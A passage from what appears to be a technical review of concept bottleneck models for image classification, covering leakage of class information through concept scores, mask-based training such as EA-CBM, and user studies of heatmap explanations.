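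### Depth and receptive field

The sweep seems to contradict Raman and colleagues, who studied networks for synthetic shapes and attributed locality leakage to depth rather than the receptive field. Locality leakage is the most that an edit outside a concept's region can change the prediction for that concept.

Depth and receptive field could both matter. Raman and colleagues changed the depth and kept the receptive field after the convolutions fixed. Saralajew and colleagues changed the receptive field and kept the depth roughly fixed, since a BagNet has as many layers as the ResNet-50 it comes from.

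In the BagNet-33 model, the fixed receptive field limits the concept score itself, because the score is the highest value from any single patch. In the networks for synthetic shapes, it limited only the output of the convolutions. If each score had depended only on pixels inside its concept's region, edits elsewhere could not have changed it, and locality leakage would have been zero.

Later layers probably combined information from the whole picture. The concepts were tied to positions, such as whether the shape on the left was a triangle, and a network that only takes the highest value over all patches discards position. Detecting these concepts requires a layer that treats positions differently, such as a fully connected one. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) explains that a unit in a fully connected network depends on the entire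 input. It also shows that pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually have far more influence than those near its edge, so two networks with receptive fields of equal size may use different amounts of the image.

The studies also differ in their data and measurements. The synthetic shapes were independent of one another, so seeing the other shapes did not help predict a given one. CUB's concepts are labelled by class, which makes the head a good predictor of almost every concept. Raman and colleagues searched for the most damaging edit, while Saralajew and colleagues used ordinary photographs to measure how much the scores reveal about the species.

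The BagNet-33 model would probably do badly on locality leakage too. Suppose a bird has plain wings and a low "striped wing" score. Pasting a small piece of striped wing into the background would create a new highest-scoring patch and raise the score sharply, even though the bird's wings haven't changed. We could still identify exactly which pixels the new score came from.

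## Tests of whether the class prediction depends only on the concepts

Suppose every concept heatmap were perfect, so that the map for "striped wing" highlighted the wing and the score really did come from there. The maps would still not explain why the model predicted "woodpecker" if the class head also used information that the concepts don't express. This can happen even when the image affects the class only through the concept scores, as Koh and colleagues require, because each score is a number that can carry more information than whether the wing is striped.

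### Bypasses and decimals

Extra information can reach the class head through a bypass, a path from the image that avoids the concept scores. Hybrid post-hoc CBMs have one by design. A CEM has one too, because its head receives a vector for each concept while the user sees only a probability.

Soft concept scores can leak class information even when the head receives no other input. Suppose two species, A and B, both have striped wings, and the concept predictor gives "striped wing" a score of 0.9 for every photograph of A and 0.8 for every photograph of B. If the head computes A's total as 10 × the score and sets B's total to a constant 8.5, A's total is higher for every photograph of A and lower for every photograph of B, so the head can separate the species using a concept they share.

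| Photograph | Score | A's total | B's total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 0.9 | 9.0 | 8.5 | A |
| Species B | 0.8 | 8.0 | 8.5 | B |
| Species B, after a user sets the score to 1 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 8.5 | A |

The model always distinguishes the two species, although its only concept, a striped wing, is true of both. It encodes the species in the decimals of the concept score. When a user confirms that the wing is striped, the score is set to 1, which removes the decimals and can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Rounding the scores would have the same effect.

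A bypass leaves a heatmap incomplete because the map covers only one of the routes to the class. Leakage makes the map misleading, even if it correctly traces most of the 0.8 to the wing. The missing 0.1 separated B from A, and that difference could depend on the beak but would barely show on the map.

### One concept at a time

Margeloiu and colleagues tested for leakage in the knee x-ray task by training CBMs with a single concept. They compared each model's error in predicting the arthritis grade with the error of a head given the true value of the same concept. The table gives the root mean square error for three of the ten concepts and for all ten together.

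| Model | Concept 1 | Concept 3 | Concept 10 | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent CBM | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model's error was between 0.44 and 0.50 with any single concept, hardly worse than with all ten. It was lowest with concept 10, which gives little information about the grade. The unit named after the concept had evidently learned to estimate the grade. Margeloiu and colleagues note that the result depends on λ, the weight of the concept loss, for which they used Koh and colleagues' value.

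The sequential and independent models stayed much closer to the true concepts, which suggests that the class loss causes the problem. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage without the class loss. They trained a network to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data that contained no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were always absent. A second network then classified digits as odd or even from those two scores alone, and was right 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

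Their explanation is that a soft score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", and so carries information about where the image lies relative to the others. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the digits varied, and that direction alone is enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy.

When the concept list is incomplete, the concept scores can also carry information about the missing concepts. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the class was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true. A joint CBM with concepts for only two of the facts reached an AUC of 0.999, although the true answers to those two allow only 0.875. Adding an unnamed third unit for the missing fact didn't stop the named units from carrying information beyond their own concepts.

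Marton Havasi and colleagues also studied leakage in soft scores in 2022 and proposed hard scores as a remedy. Saralajew and colleagues note that researchers often assume hard scores prevent leakage.

### Recovering the class from the displayed scores

Saralajew and colleagues looked for bypasses on CUB by freezing trained models, fitting a new linear classifier to the concept scores and comparing its accuracy with each model's own. They repeated the test with rounded scores and, for the CEM, with its internal vectors.

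| Model | Labels | Model's own accuracy | From scores | From rounded scores | From vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| CEM | Per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Joint CBM | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| Joint CBM | Per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |

Predicting the class from the CEM's displayed scores is 7.2 points less accurate than the CEM itself with class-level labels, and 15.3 points less accurate with per-image labels. Using its vectors recovers nearly all of the difference, so the missing information is in the vectors, which users don't see.

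The joint CBM is a useful check on the method because its head has no second path. The new classifier still falls 3.6 points short with class-level labels, perhaps because the original head and concept predictor were trained together. Part of the CEM's 7.2-point gap could have a similar cause. With per-image labels, the joint CBM's gap is only 1.0 point, so the CEM's 15.3-point gap is much harder to explain this way.

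Rounding makes almost no difference with class-level labels, because a species' list of labels is enough to identify it without decimals. With per-image labels, rounding lowers the CEM's accuracy to 38.8%, close to the 37.5% that the workers' own answers supported. The joint CBM stays well above that level even after rounding.

A gap in accuracy is only a lower limit on how often the two classifiers disagree, since they can be right equally often on different photographs. Kumar and Ahuja use a stricter comparison in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. They study ordinary networks whose predictions are explained after training by an algorithm that discovers its own concepts, and they distinguish these explanations from CBMs. Their test multiplies each concept's value by its stated importance, adds up the products, and compares the total for every class with the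 network's output. It therefore measures whether a reader could work out the prediction from the explanation.

On object photographs, the best of seven methods agreed with the network's top class 99.2% of the time but assigned 19.5% of the probability to different classes than the network did. For example, if the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the explanation gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the top class is the same but a fifth of the probability has moved. Another method agreed on the top class 99.7% of the time but misplaced 38.4% of the probability.

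Kumar and Ahuja checked the measure by replacing the importances in a perfect explanation with random numbers. The misplaced probability rose from zero to 86.2%, while agreement on the top class fell only to 97.5%. An older measure that ignores the importances still gave a perfect score. A plain CBM with a linear head would pass this test trivially, because the head computes the same sum. For a CEM, a version of the test that used only the displayed probabilities could measure how far a user's reading of the concepts differs from the prediction.

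### Information that training never removes

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega trace leakage to the training objective in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). The concept loss rewards a unit for predicting its concept, but nothing penalises it for carrying other information.

They left some known facts off the concept list and measured how much the concept units revealed about each one beyond what the true concepts reveal:

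share of uncertainty removed = (H(n | c) − H(n | c, z)) / H(n)

Here n is the hidden fact, c the true concepts, z the values of the concept units and H the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. MPI3D is a set of pictures of an object in varying positions, and the task was to name the object's shape. The hidden facts were the object's horizontal position, which Almudévar and colleagues treat as relevant to the task, and its vertical position, which they treat as irrelevant. In CUB they hid 15 groups of attributes and used 12 as concepts.

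| Model | MPI3D, relevant fact | MPI3D, irrelevant fact | MPI3D accuracy | CUB, hidden attributes | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 11.3% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| CBM | 28.1% | 7.4% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| CEM | 43.2% | 15.5% | 100.0% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Autoregressive CBM (hard scores) | 28.2% | 8.7% | 24.2% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

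On MPI3D, the CBM's units kept most of the hidden information that the ordinary network had, and the CEM's vectors kept even more. The autoregressive CBM, which uses earlier concept predictions to make later ones, kept as much as the plain CBM. But its head receives only the rounded values, and its accuracy of 24.2% suggests that it could not use the rest of the information.

Almudévar and colleagues' own design, Minimal CBM, adds a penalty that pulls each unit towards 3 if its concept is present and −3 if it is absent, which discourages any other variation. On MPI3D, a strong penalty removed the hidden information but also most of the accuracy. A weak penalty left 10.7% of the information about the relevant fact and an accuracy of 92.7%.

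The low figures for CUB are weak evidence that its models don't leak. Concept accuracies of around 96% suggest that the labels were assigned per species, not per image. If so, 12 groups of attributes may nearly identify the species, and therefore all the hidden attributes, leaving little uncertainty about them for the units to remove.

### What hard scores cost

Alshami and colleagues measure leakage one concept at a time, using a score from Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. For a predicted concept c, its true label a and the class t, the score is

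leakage = max(0, (I(c; t) − I(a; t)) / H(t))

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells about the other. With four equally common species, H(t) is 2 bits. If two of them have striped wings, the true label supplies 1 bit. A score with a different value for each species supplies 2 bits, so its leakage is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. Rounding it to the true label brings the leakage to zero.

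Models with hard scores had almost no leakage on any of the three datasets in CBM-Bench. Their accuracy depended heavily on the dataset.

| Dataset | Hard scores | Soft scores | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true concepts reached about 12% accuracy. The hard models therefore did nearly as well as the concepts allow. The soft models predicted concepts with 98% or 99% accuracy, but roughly 60 percentage points of their class accuracy must come from information that the concept labels don't contain.

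The leakage score compares each prediction with its class-level label and ignores how the model made it. A model that recognises a woodpecker from its head and then reports "striped wing" has zero leakage, because its prediction contains exactly as much class information as the label. Rounding predictions to hard scores seems to remove leakage on CUB with no apparent downside, but it doesn't remove this shortcut.

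The same applies to independent training, which Margeloiu and colleagues think may be the only kind that works as intended. The head is trained on true yes-or-no concept labels, so it can't learn to use extra information carried in the decimals of predicted concept scores. But the concept predictor can still take the same shortcut.

### Names that don't fit the scores

Post-hoc CBMs have a more basic problem, since even random directions can replace their concept vectors with little loss of accuracy. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain that each score is a weighted sum of the network's features, and a head can recover the features from enough of these sums. For two features u and v, the scores 2u + v and u − v add up to 3u, which gives u and then v. The head can then classify as the original network did, regardless of which concepts the scores are named after.

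Their test on synthetic shapes in 36 classes, in which a correct-rule head replaced the learned one, covered several ways of learning the concepts.

| Images and labels used to learn the concepts | Concept accuracy | Learned head | Correct-rule head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Task images, labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Very different images, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
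| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned head's accuracy did not reveal any of the failures in the concepts. Random labelling errors did little harm because they averaged out during training, but consistent errors, such as labelling a boat wherever there is water, teach the model a different concept. Grounding DINO, an object detector, often missed the concepts in these drawings. The model trained on its labels still had 85% concept accuracy, probably because most concepts are absent from any one picture. However, applying the correct rule to that model's predicted concepts was only slightly more accurate than guessing.

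Schmalwasser and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from leakage, since either can occur without the other. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) limit the number of concepts that contribute to a decision. This gives the head fewer scores from which to rebuild the features, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining scores match their names.

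### When the concept list is incomplete

Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues against eliminating all leakage, because real concept lists are usually incomplete and a model without leakage therefore has to give up accuracy. He calls leakage benign if it supplies what the list lacks and each concept's own information stays in a separate component that a user can change.

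His main example uses only 22 of the CUB concepts. An independent CBM classified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid CBM with 500 extra unnamed units reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about equally well (AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%). It also responded when a user corrected its concepts, because its training included an additional class loss computed with every concept set to its true value. Large hybrids trained without this loss barely improved after such corrections.

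Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which five weights were largest for each species in the two models' heads. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 for two independent CBMs that differed only in their random starting point. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0.

This is good evidence that a model can use its concepts despite leakage, but it doesn't make them a full explanation of the prediction. The hybrid was right on at least a quarter of the test photographs where the independent model was wrong, and the unnamed units are the obvious source of that gain. Even when five large weights match, 500 smaller ones can decide close cases. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions from an incomplete list of concepts either. That is a reasonable case for using the hybrid, but anyone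 who wants to know which image region drove its prediction would also need a heatmap for the unnamed units.

### What a successful correction proves

Another defence of CBMs is that users can correct the predicted concepts. If correcting "curved beak" improves the class prediction, the prediction depends on that concept, even if nobody knows which part of the image produced its score. Margeloiu and colleagues doubt most other claims for CBMs, but they accept that corrections may give some understanding of which concepts are important.

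Correcting a concept score tests only the step from concepts to class. The correction replaces the concept predictor's score, so it can't test where that score came from. Suppose two models give a woodpecker's "striped wing" a score of 0.1. The first does so because the wing is in shadow. The second never uses the wing and instead infers stripes from a red crown, which is out of view. If both models use the earlier woodpecker weights, correcting the score to 0.7 adds 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 to the total in each.

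Espinosa Zarlenga made the same point with a trained network. He picked 22 units in an ordinary bird classifier and, without a concept loss, trained the network to classify correctly when the true concept values replaced the units' own values. Corrections then improved its predictions. The units' own values predicted the concepts with an AUC of only 80.8%, so useful corrections don't require accurate concept scores, let alone scores based on the right image region.

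Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting many concepts in a plain CBM sometimes increased its error, as one would expect if the corrections erased class information from the concept scores.

Simulated corrections are especially weak evidence on CUB because they usually copy the class-level labels, so replacing all 112 scores nearly gives the head the species. The knee x-rays provide a better test because they have per-image labels, but those corrections don't show which part of the image a score came from either.

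The difference matters most for a bird that doesn't look typical of its species. Suppose a female woodpecker has no red crown, but the model recognises the species from other features and gives "red crown" its usual 0.9. The woodpecker's total is 2.65 and the rival's is 1.75, so the prediction is right. If a user corrects "red crown" to zero, the totals fall to 0.85 and 1.30, and the prediction becomes wrong. Repeating the simulated corrections on CUB with the workers' per-image answers would show how often this happens.

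## Experiments that train concepts on marked regions

A concept label such as "striped wing" doesn't specify where the wing is. Some datasets also have masks that mark the pixels of each part, and a model can learn from those too. Yan and colleagues tested this in detail with EA-CBM. Their experiments separately examine whether training on masks moves the heatmap's highlighted area onto the right part and whether it makes the concept score depend on that part.

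EA-CBM's image network is the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, which produces a 16-by-16 grid of feature vectors. Yan and colleagues froze all its blocks except the last, which they trained together with the concept layer. Each concept has one set of weights, called a filter, that turns the grid into a map, and the average of the map is the concept score. A linear head predicts the class from the standardised scores. The model needs masks only during training.

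### Three training objectives

EA-CBM adds three losses to the usual concept and class losses. The added losses apply only to photographs with masks, and each training step uses one concept that the photograph shows.

The matching loss links the look of a region to the right concept. Write r for the average feature vector inside the mask and wₖ for the filter of concept k. The loss is

−log [ exp(cos(r, wₖ) / 0.12) / sum over concepts j of exp(cos(r, wⱼ) / 0.12) ]

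Suppose the features of a wing have a cosine of 0.50 with the filter for "striped wing", 0.38 with "red crown" and 0.26 with "curved beak". The fraction is then 0.67 and the loss 0.41. Training lowers the loss by turning the wing's features towards the "striped wing" filter and away from the others. The sum also includes other concepts that are true of the same wing. If the wing is both striped and brown, the two concepts compete, and the loss can't be close to zero for both.

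A filter that matches the wing could still respond strongly elsewhere. The grounding loss therefore acts on the whole map. Let hₖ(p) be the map's value at location p without the concept's bias, and let s(u) = log(1 + exp(u)), which is near zero when u is very negative and near u when u is large. The loss is

½ × [ average inside the mask of s(−hₖ(p) / 0.2) + average outside the mask of s(hₖ(p) / 0.2) ]

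This pushes values up inside the mask and down outside it. Because the two averages have equal weight, a small part counts as much as a large one. In the earlier 2-by-2 example, the "striped wing" map without its bias was 1.65 on the wing and 0.05, −0.05 and −0.25 elsewhere. The loss is 0.28, nearly all of it from the three locations outside the wing.

The perturbation loss acts on the concept score instead of the map. It compares the original photograph with copies in which a mixture of blurred image content and noise replaces either the concept's own region or a control region. A control region is another labelled part or a shifted copy of the mask. If T is the change in the score when the concept's own region goes and C the change for a control, the loss is

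s(0.25 − (C − T)) + ½ × s(0.25 + T) + ½ × ℓ(C)

where ℓ(C) is a penalty that grows with the size of C in either direction. The first term rewards a larger drop for the concept's own region than for the control. The model could achieve that difference by raising the score for control edits, so the second term rewards a drop from the original score and the third keeps the control score close to it.

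For example, if editing the wing lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.3 and editing the breast lowers it to 0.35, then T is −0.4, C is −0.35 and the loss is 1.14. If editing the breast had no effect, the loss would be 0.93.

### Where the heat falls

Yan and colleagues measured location with the trustworthiness score, which counts a heatmap as correct if a 90-pixel box around its peak reaches the right part. EA-CBM scored between 83.2 and 99.9 on six datasets, beating the best of twelve earlier CBMs on each by 8.6 to 42.2 points. This comparison is uneven because only one of the twelve was trained with masks. A fairer comparison is with EA-CBM trained without the three region losses. The table shows single training runs.

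| Dataset | Score, no masks | Score, masks on 5% of images | Score, all masks | Class accuracy, no masks | Class accuracy, all masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS (objects) | 39.9 | 69.2 | 83.6 | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Pascal-Part (animals, vehicles) | 35.6 | 86.1 | 89.7 | 96.7% | 96.5% |
| MonuMAI (buildings) | 49.2 | 78.1 | 91.3 | 91.9% | 93.5% |
| FunnyBirds (synthetic birds) | 33.2 | 97.8 | 99.6 | 94.6% | 94.6% |
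| CUB | 17.8 | 81.7 | 98.4 | 86.2% | 85.9% |
| CelebA (faces) | 64.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 40.9% | 41.2% |

Masks on 5% of the training images (53 for MonuMAI and 200 for CUB) gave most of the improvement. Accuracy hardly changed on any dataset, and the 1.6-point gain on MonuMAI comes from about five test images. With the smaller network RN50, EA-CBM also had the best trustworthiness scores on all six datasets. However, it named only 54.3% of CUB birds correctly, compared with 67.1% for a linear classifier on the same network's features. Yan and colleagues report no RN50 version without the region losses, so something else may have lowered the accuracy.

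A model can locate a part without reliably distinguishing its variants. When Yan and colleagues froze the whole image network and trained only the concept layer and class head, the score on FunnyBirds was still 95.7. But the concepts in that dataset are variants of parts, such as four types of beak, and the model with the frozen network was much worse than the full model at telling them apart. Its average precision, which measures how well a concept's scores rank images with the concept above images without it, was 63.4%, against 99.4% for the full model.

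The same happened when they withheld concept labels as well as masks from 95% of the images. On MonuMAI, the trustworthiness score was 67.9, still higher than that of every earlier CBM. The average precision for concepts, however, fell from 81.5% to 47.2%.

### Whether the score depends on the marked region

Yan and colleagues then removed regions from test photographs. They enlarged each mask by 3 pixels, softened its edge and filled it with the average colour of the rest of the image. As controls, they removed up to two regions of the same shape elsewhere on the same object. They started with at most 3,000 cases per dataset and kept the 469 to 2,788 that had a valid control. A part that covers most of an object leaves no room for a control, so the test favours smaller parts.

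The table compares where the heat fell with how often removing the concept's own part lowered the concept's score more than the controls did. If the score didn't depend on the right part at all, the second figure would be about 50%.

| Region losses in training | CUB, trustworthiness score | CUB, own part lowers score more | PACO-LVIS, trustworthiness score | PACO-LVIS, own part lowers score more |
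|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 66.3% | 39.9 | 57.1% |
| Matching | 96.5 | 67.4% | 77.4 | 59.2% |
| Grounding | 86.5 | 65.6% | 60.6 | 58.5% |
| Perturbation | 23.5 | 95.2% | 44.4 | 77.2% |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2 | 66.6% | 82.9 | 61.3% |
| All three | 98.4 | 96.1% | 83.6 | 78.2% |

On these two datasets, the heatmap's location is almost unrelated to the region the score depends on. Matching and grounding together put the CUB heatmap on the right part nearly every time but did not change the score's dependence on that part. With the perturbation loss alone, the score depended on the right part in most cases, although the heatmap usually peaked somewhere else. A heatmap's location is therefore poor evidence of whether a model uses the right region.

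The link is stronger for faces. On CelebA, the matching loss alone raised the share of cases in which the concept's own part mattered more, from 76.1% to 91.2%.

Dropping the perturbation loss from the full model lowered the trustworthiness score on PACO-LVIS only from 83.6 to 82.9. But on every dataset, it reduced the average fall in a concept's score after that concept's region was removed. Across datasets, this fall ranged from 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations of the concept's score over the test images with the loss, and from 0.10 to 0.84 without it. Control removals lowered the score by at most 0.21 with or without the loss. The loss made the fall 9.5 times as large on CUB, but only 1.3 times as large on FunnyBirds.

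If a concept is present in 10% of images and its score takes one value when the concept is present and another when it is absent, the two values are 3.3 standard deviations apart. A fall of 0.20 is a small fraction of that distance, so even with all three losses, some concept scores hardly change when their region is removed.

### How a well-placed map can have little effect

One explanation is that the transformer moves information between patches, as in the mixing network from the theory section. Averaging the map can also have this effect, even without mixing.

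Suppose a bird's eye covers 3 of the 256 patches. Without the bias, the map for "black eye" is 2.0 on those three patches and −0.5 on the other 253. The eye adds 3 × 2.0 / 256 = 0.02 to the concept score, while the rest of the image subtracts 0.49. In another photograph, the eye looks the same but the rest of the map is −0.4. The score is now 0.10 higher, and this increase is about four times the eye's contribution.

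Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so both photographs would produce the same heatmap, with one bright spot on the eye. The grounding loss would also be low for both. Reporting how much of the score's variation comes from values inside the mask and how much from values outside it would show how common this is.

### Models that restrict what a concept can see

A designer can also cut the image into parts before the model scores any concept, instead of training the map. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) does this with a segmentation network. Its model, PGCM, blacks out everything except one part, finds the prototype (a learned example image) most similar to that part, and assigns the prototype's concepts to the part. Pixels outside the part can affect its concepts only through the segmentation network, which uses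 the whole image to outline the part.

Users can also inspect and correct the prototypes. When Colamonaco and colleagues trained PGCM on coloured digits with partly wrong labels, removing the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%. On CelebA, PGCM's concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for an ordinary CBM. PGCM matched the CBM on CUB, but the researchers treated each CUB photograph as a single part, so that result provides no evidence about smaller regions.

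PGCM was the only earlier model in Yan and colleagues' comparison that learned from masks, and it did well in their removal test. On MonuMAI, removing a concept's own part lowered the score more than control edits did, and the difference was 15.2 times the average size of the control changes, compared with 7.7 times for EA-CBM. PGCM also led on this measure on PACO-LVIS and Pascal-Part. But removing the concept's own part lowered the score more than the control edit in only 85.1% of the MonuMAI cases, compared with 95.5% for EA-CBM. Blacking out the rest of the image probably prevents many control edits from lowering the score, which increases the first measure. The second measure counts a case as a failure if neither edit changes the score.

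Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, likewise segment the image automatically and combine the concept evidence from each segment. They argue that earlier models with concept maps offer few ways to measure how much each region contributes to the class. They also compare their model with methods designed to resist misleading correlations in the training data.

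Ramachandram's model restricts each concept to the vector for its body part and needs labelled points, though very few, to put the attention on the right part. With points on about 27 training images, the strongest attention was at the right part in 52.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% with no points and 70.4% with points on all 5,394. Species accuracy was 88.5% with 27 labelled images and 88.9% with all of them. Here too, attention on the right region didn't guarantee a correct concept score. In a photograph of a Tennessee warbler, the model located the concepts correctly but predicted three of them wrongly, each with a probability of at least 0.97.

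### Training without marked regions

Other designs avoid the expense of location labels, but then have nothing to correct a map that highlights the wrong part. SL-CBM is trained with a penalty that encourages each location to respond to only a few concepts. On RIVAL-10, Zhang and colleagues found that 44.6% of the area its concept maps highlighted was inside the correct mask, compared with 39.3% for CSS, an earlier model whose maps came from Grad-CAM. SL-CBM did slightly worse on overlap, which also counts the parts of the mask that a map misses, scoring 16.2% against 17.1%.

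In *Catch Your Concepts*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) make each concept's map more compact. Their Loc-CBM places a soft circular window around the map's peak and shrinks it during training, while a loss pulls the map towards what remains inside. On CUB, the error between the maps and the labelled part positions fell from 6.892 to 0.959, and accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary network. Some of the reduction in error could come from the maps having less heat overall. Because the window follows the peak, a "striped wing" map that peaks on the head will be concentrated there. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss the right features when classes look alike or when the data contain misleading correlations.

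For CBMs that take their concept scores from CLIP, Kazmierczak and colleagues split each similarity score into contributions from individual patches and attention heads. They filter out the outlier patches, separate activity on the object from activity on surroundings that suggest it, and include only the object's share in the concept score. This addresses a problem they had found on CUB, where CLIP's score for a part was no higher when the part was visible. They report a limited loss of accuracy.

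GenCBM, which Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, predicts concepts from a code that an image generator can use to redraw a medical image. To locate a concept, it shifts the code in the concept's direction by several amounts, redraws the image each time and marks the pixels that change consistently. On skin photographs, its average F1 score for concepts was 63%, the same as for a model trained on regions marked by people. The evidence for its maps consists of example pictures. Shifting the code for one concept may also change others that usually occur with it, and Fang and colleagues use small shifts to limit this.

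### Training on the test's own criterion

A trustworthiness score of 98.4 means less for EA-CBM than it would for an ordinary CBM, because the matching and grounding losses train the map being scored. The removal test only partly addresses this problem, because the perturbation loss trains the model for that test too. Training and testing use different fills but much the same masks, shifted controls and measured quantity.

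The versions trained with only some of the losses avoid this circularity. The version trained with only the matching and grounding losses was not trained for the removal test, and it showed no real improvement on that test on CUB. The version trained with only the perturbation loss was not trained for the heatmap test, and its score there rose by just 5.7 points. Most of the improvement on each test therefore came from training for that test.

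The perturbation loss may also teach a simpler rule than the intended one. A model could learn to lower its "striped wing" score whenever something has disturbed the area where the wing should be, but it might still give a plain wing a high score if the rest of the bird is typical of a species with striped wings. The average precision for CUB concepts was 32.8% without the region losses and 32.0% with all three, so the stronger dependence on the right part did not make the concept scores more accurate. Testing EA-CBM on SUB, whose pictures replace one attribute with another, would check whether it responds to the attribute itself.

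Training on marked regions also does not ensure that a model predicts classes from the named concepts alone. EA-CBM correctly identified the species of 85.9% of the CUB birds from its concept scores, even though those scores predicted the workers' per-image labels poorly. In the earlier audit of CUB, workers' answers about 112 concepts gave only 37.5% accuracy. EA-CBM uses 312 concepts, which should help, but its scores very likely still contain information about the species beyond the named concepts.

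### The cost of masks

Fang and colleagues object that marking regions is expensive and that each new concept or dataset needs more of it. But the results with 5% of the masks, and Ramachandram's with 27 images, are good evidence that a small amount of marking is enough to get the heat in the right location. Rough regions can also work. CUB has only points, so Yan and colleagues drew squares around them, with sides ranging from 12% of the bird's longer dimension for an eye to 32% for a wing.

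However, the removal test covered only models trained with all the masks. A few masks may be enough to shift the heatmaps but not to make the scores depend on the right parts. The two effects come from different losses, so we can't infer the second from the first.

### Valid evidence outside the mask

Marked regions can also leave out evidence that a model should use. CUB describes bill length relative to the head, as in "about the same as head". EA-CBM ties this attribute to a square on the bill, although judging it requires seeing the head too. Similarly, when a square covers only part of a long wing, the rest of the wing counts as background.

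The designers make exceptions for concepts that clearly describe the whole bird. Yan and colleagues apply no region losses to the 34 attributes for size, shape and main colour, and Ramachandram lets the size and shape concepts use the entire bird. Wan and colleagues concede that their assumption that concepts occupy small regions fails for concepts such as the background.

For the rest, the losses encourage the model to use the marked region but do not force it to. The beak's feature vector can still contain information about the head, because the transformer mixes information between patches before EA-CBM computes its maps. This mixing makes heatmaps hard to trust, but it is useful here and may explain why accuracy hardly fell. Another possibility is that the excluded evidence added little. To test which explanation holds for bill length, one could remove the head but leave the beak, and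 check whether the bill-length score changes more than the score for "black beak", which a person can judge from the beak alone.

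## Studies of people using concept explanations and heatmaps

Studies of people who use explanations measure how much people like an explanation, how well they predict the model's answers, and how many of the model's errors they catch. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and make another worse.

Suppose a model bases its "striped wing" score mainly on the red crown. Most red-crowned birds in the photographs have striped wings, so the score is usually right, and users will prefer a heatmap that highlights the wing to one that highlights the crown. Now suppose the model gives a high "striped wing" score to a red-crowned bird whose plain wing is in shadow. A faithful heatmap would highlight the crown, and the user would see that something was wrong. A heatmap that highlighted the wing would suggest that the model had detected stripes the user couldn't see, so the user would be more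 likely to accept the score. A user who trusted that heatmap would also wrongly expect a high score for a bird with striped wings and no red crown.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in medicine. If a heatmap highlights the lower left of a skin lesion and the doctor finds a suspicious feature there, the doctor will assume that the model used that feature, but the heatmap alone can't show whether it did.

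Many studies measure only whether people like an explanation, so plausible explanations score well. For *MorphoSHAP* (2026), researchers showed 43 people four heatmaps side by side and asked which gave "the clearest and most accurate explanation". The participants could judge clarity, but they couldn't see how accurately a map described the model. In the evaluation of *LLEXICORP* (2025), participants agreed with the areas highlighted for a concept only 61% of the time, and their doubts lowered their ratings of the explanations' usefulness. When they accepted both the visual pattern and the highlighted areas, they called the explanation useful 89% of the time.

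### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation on nearly 1,000 people. Two were heatmaps, from Grad-CAM and BagNet, and two came from models that compare image regions with learned prototypes. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence in the prediction. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

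In the other task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes of the same image and had to choose the correct class. The researchers hid the class names so that participants couldn't rely on their own knowledge. In one version of the task, participants chose correctly only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They nevertheless preferred a model with explanations, and would switch to one without them only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

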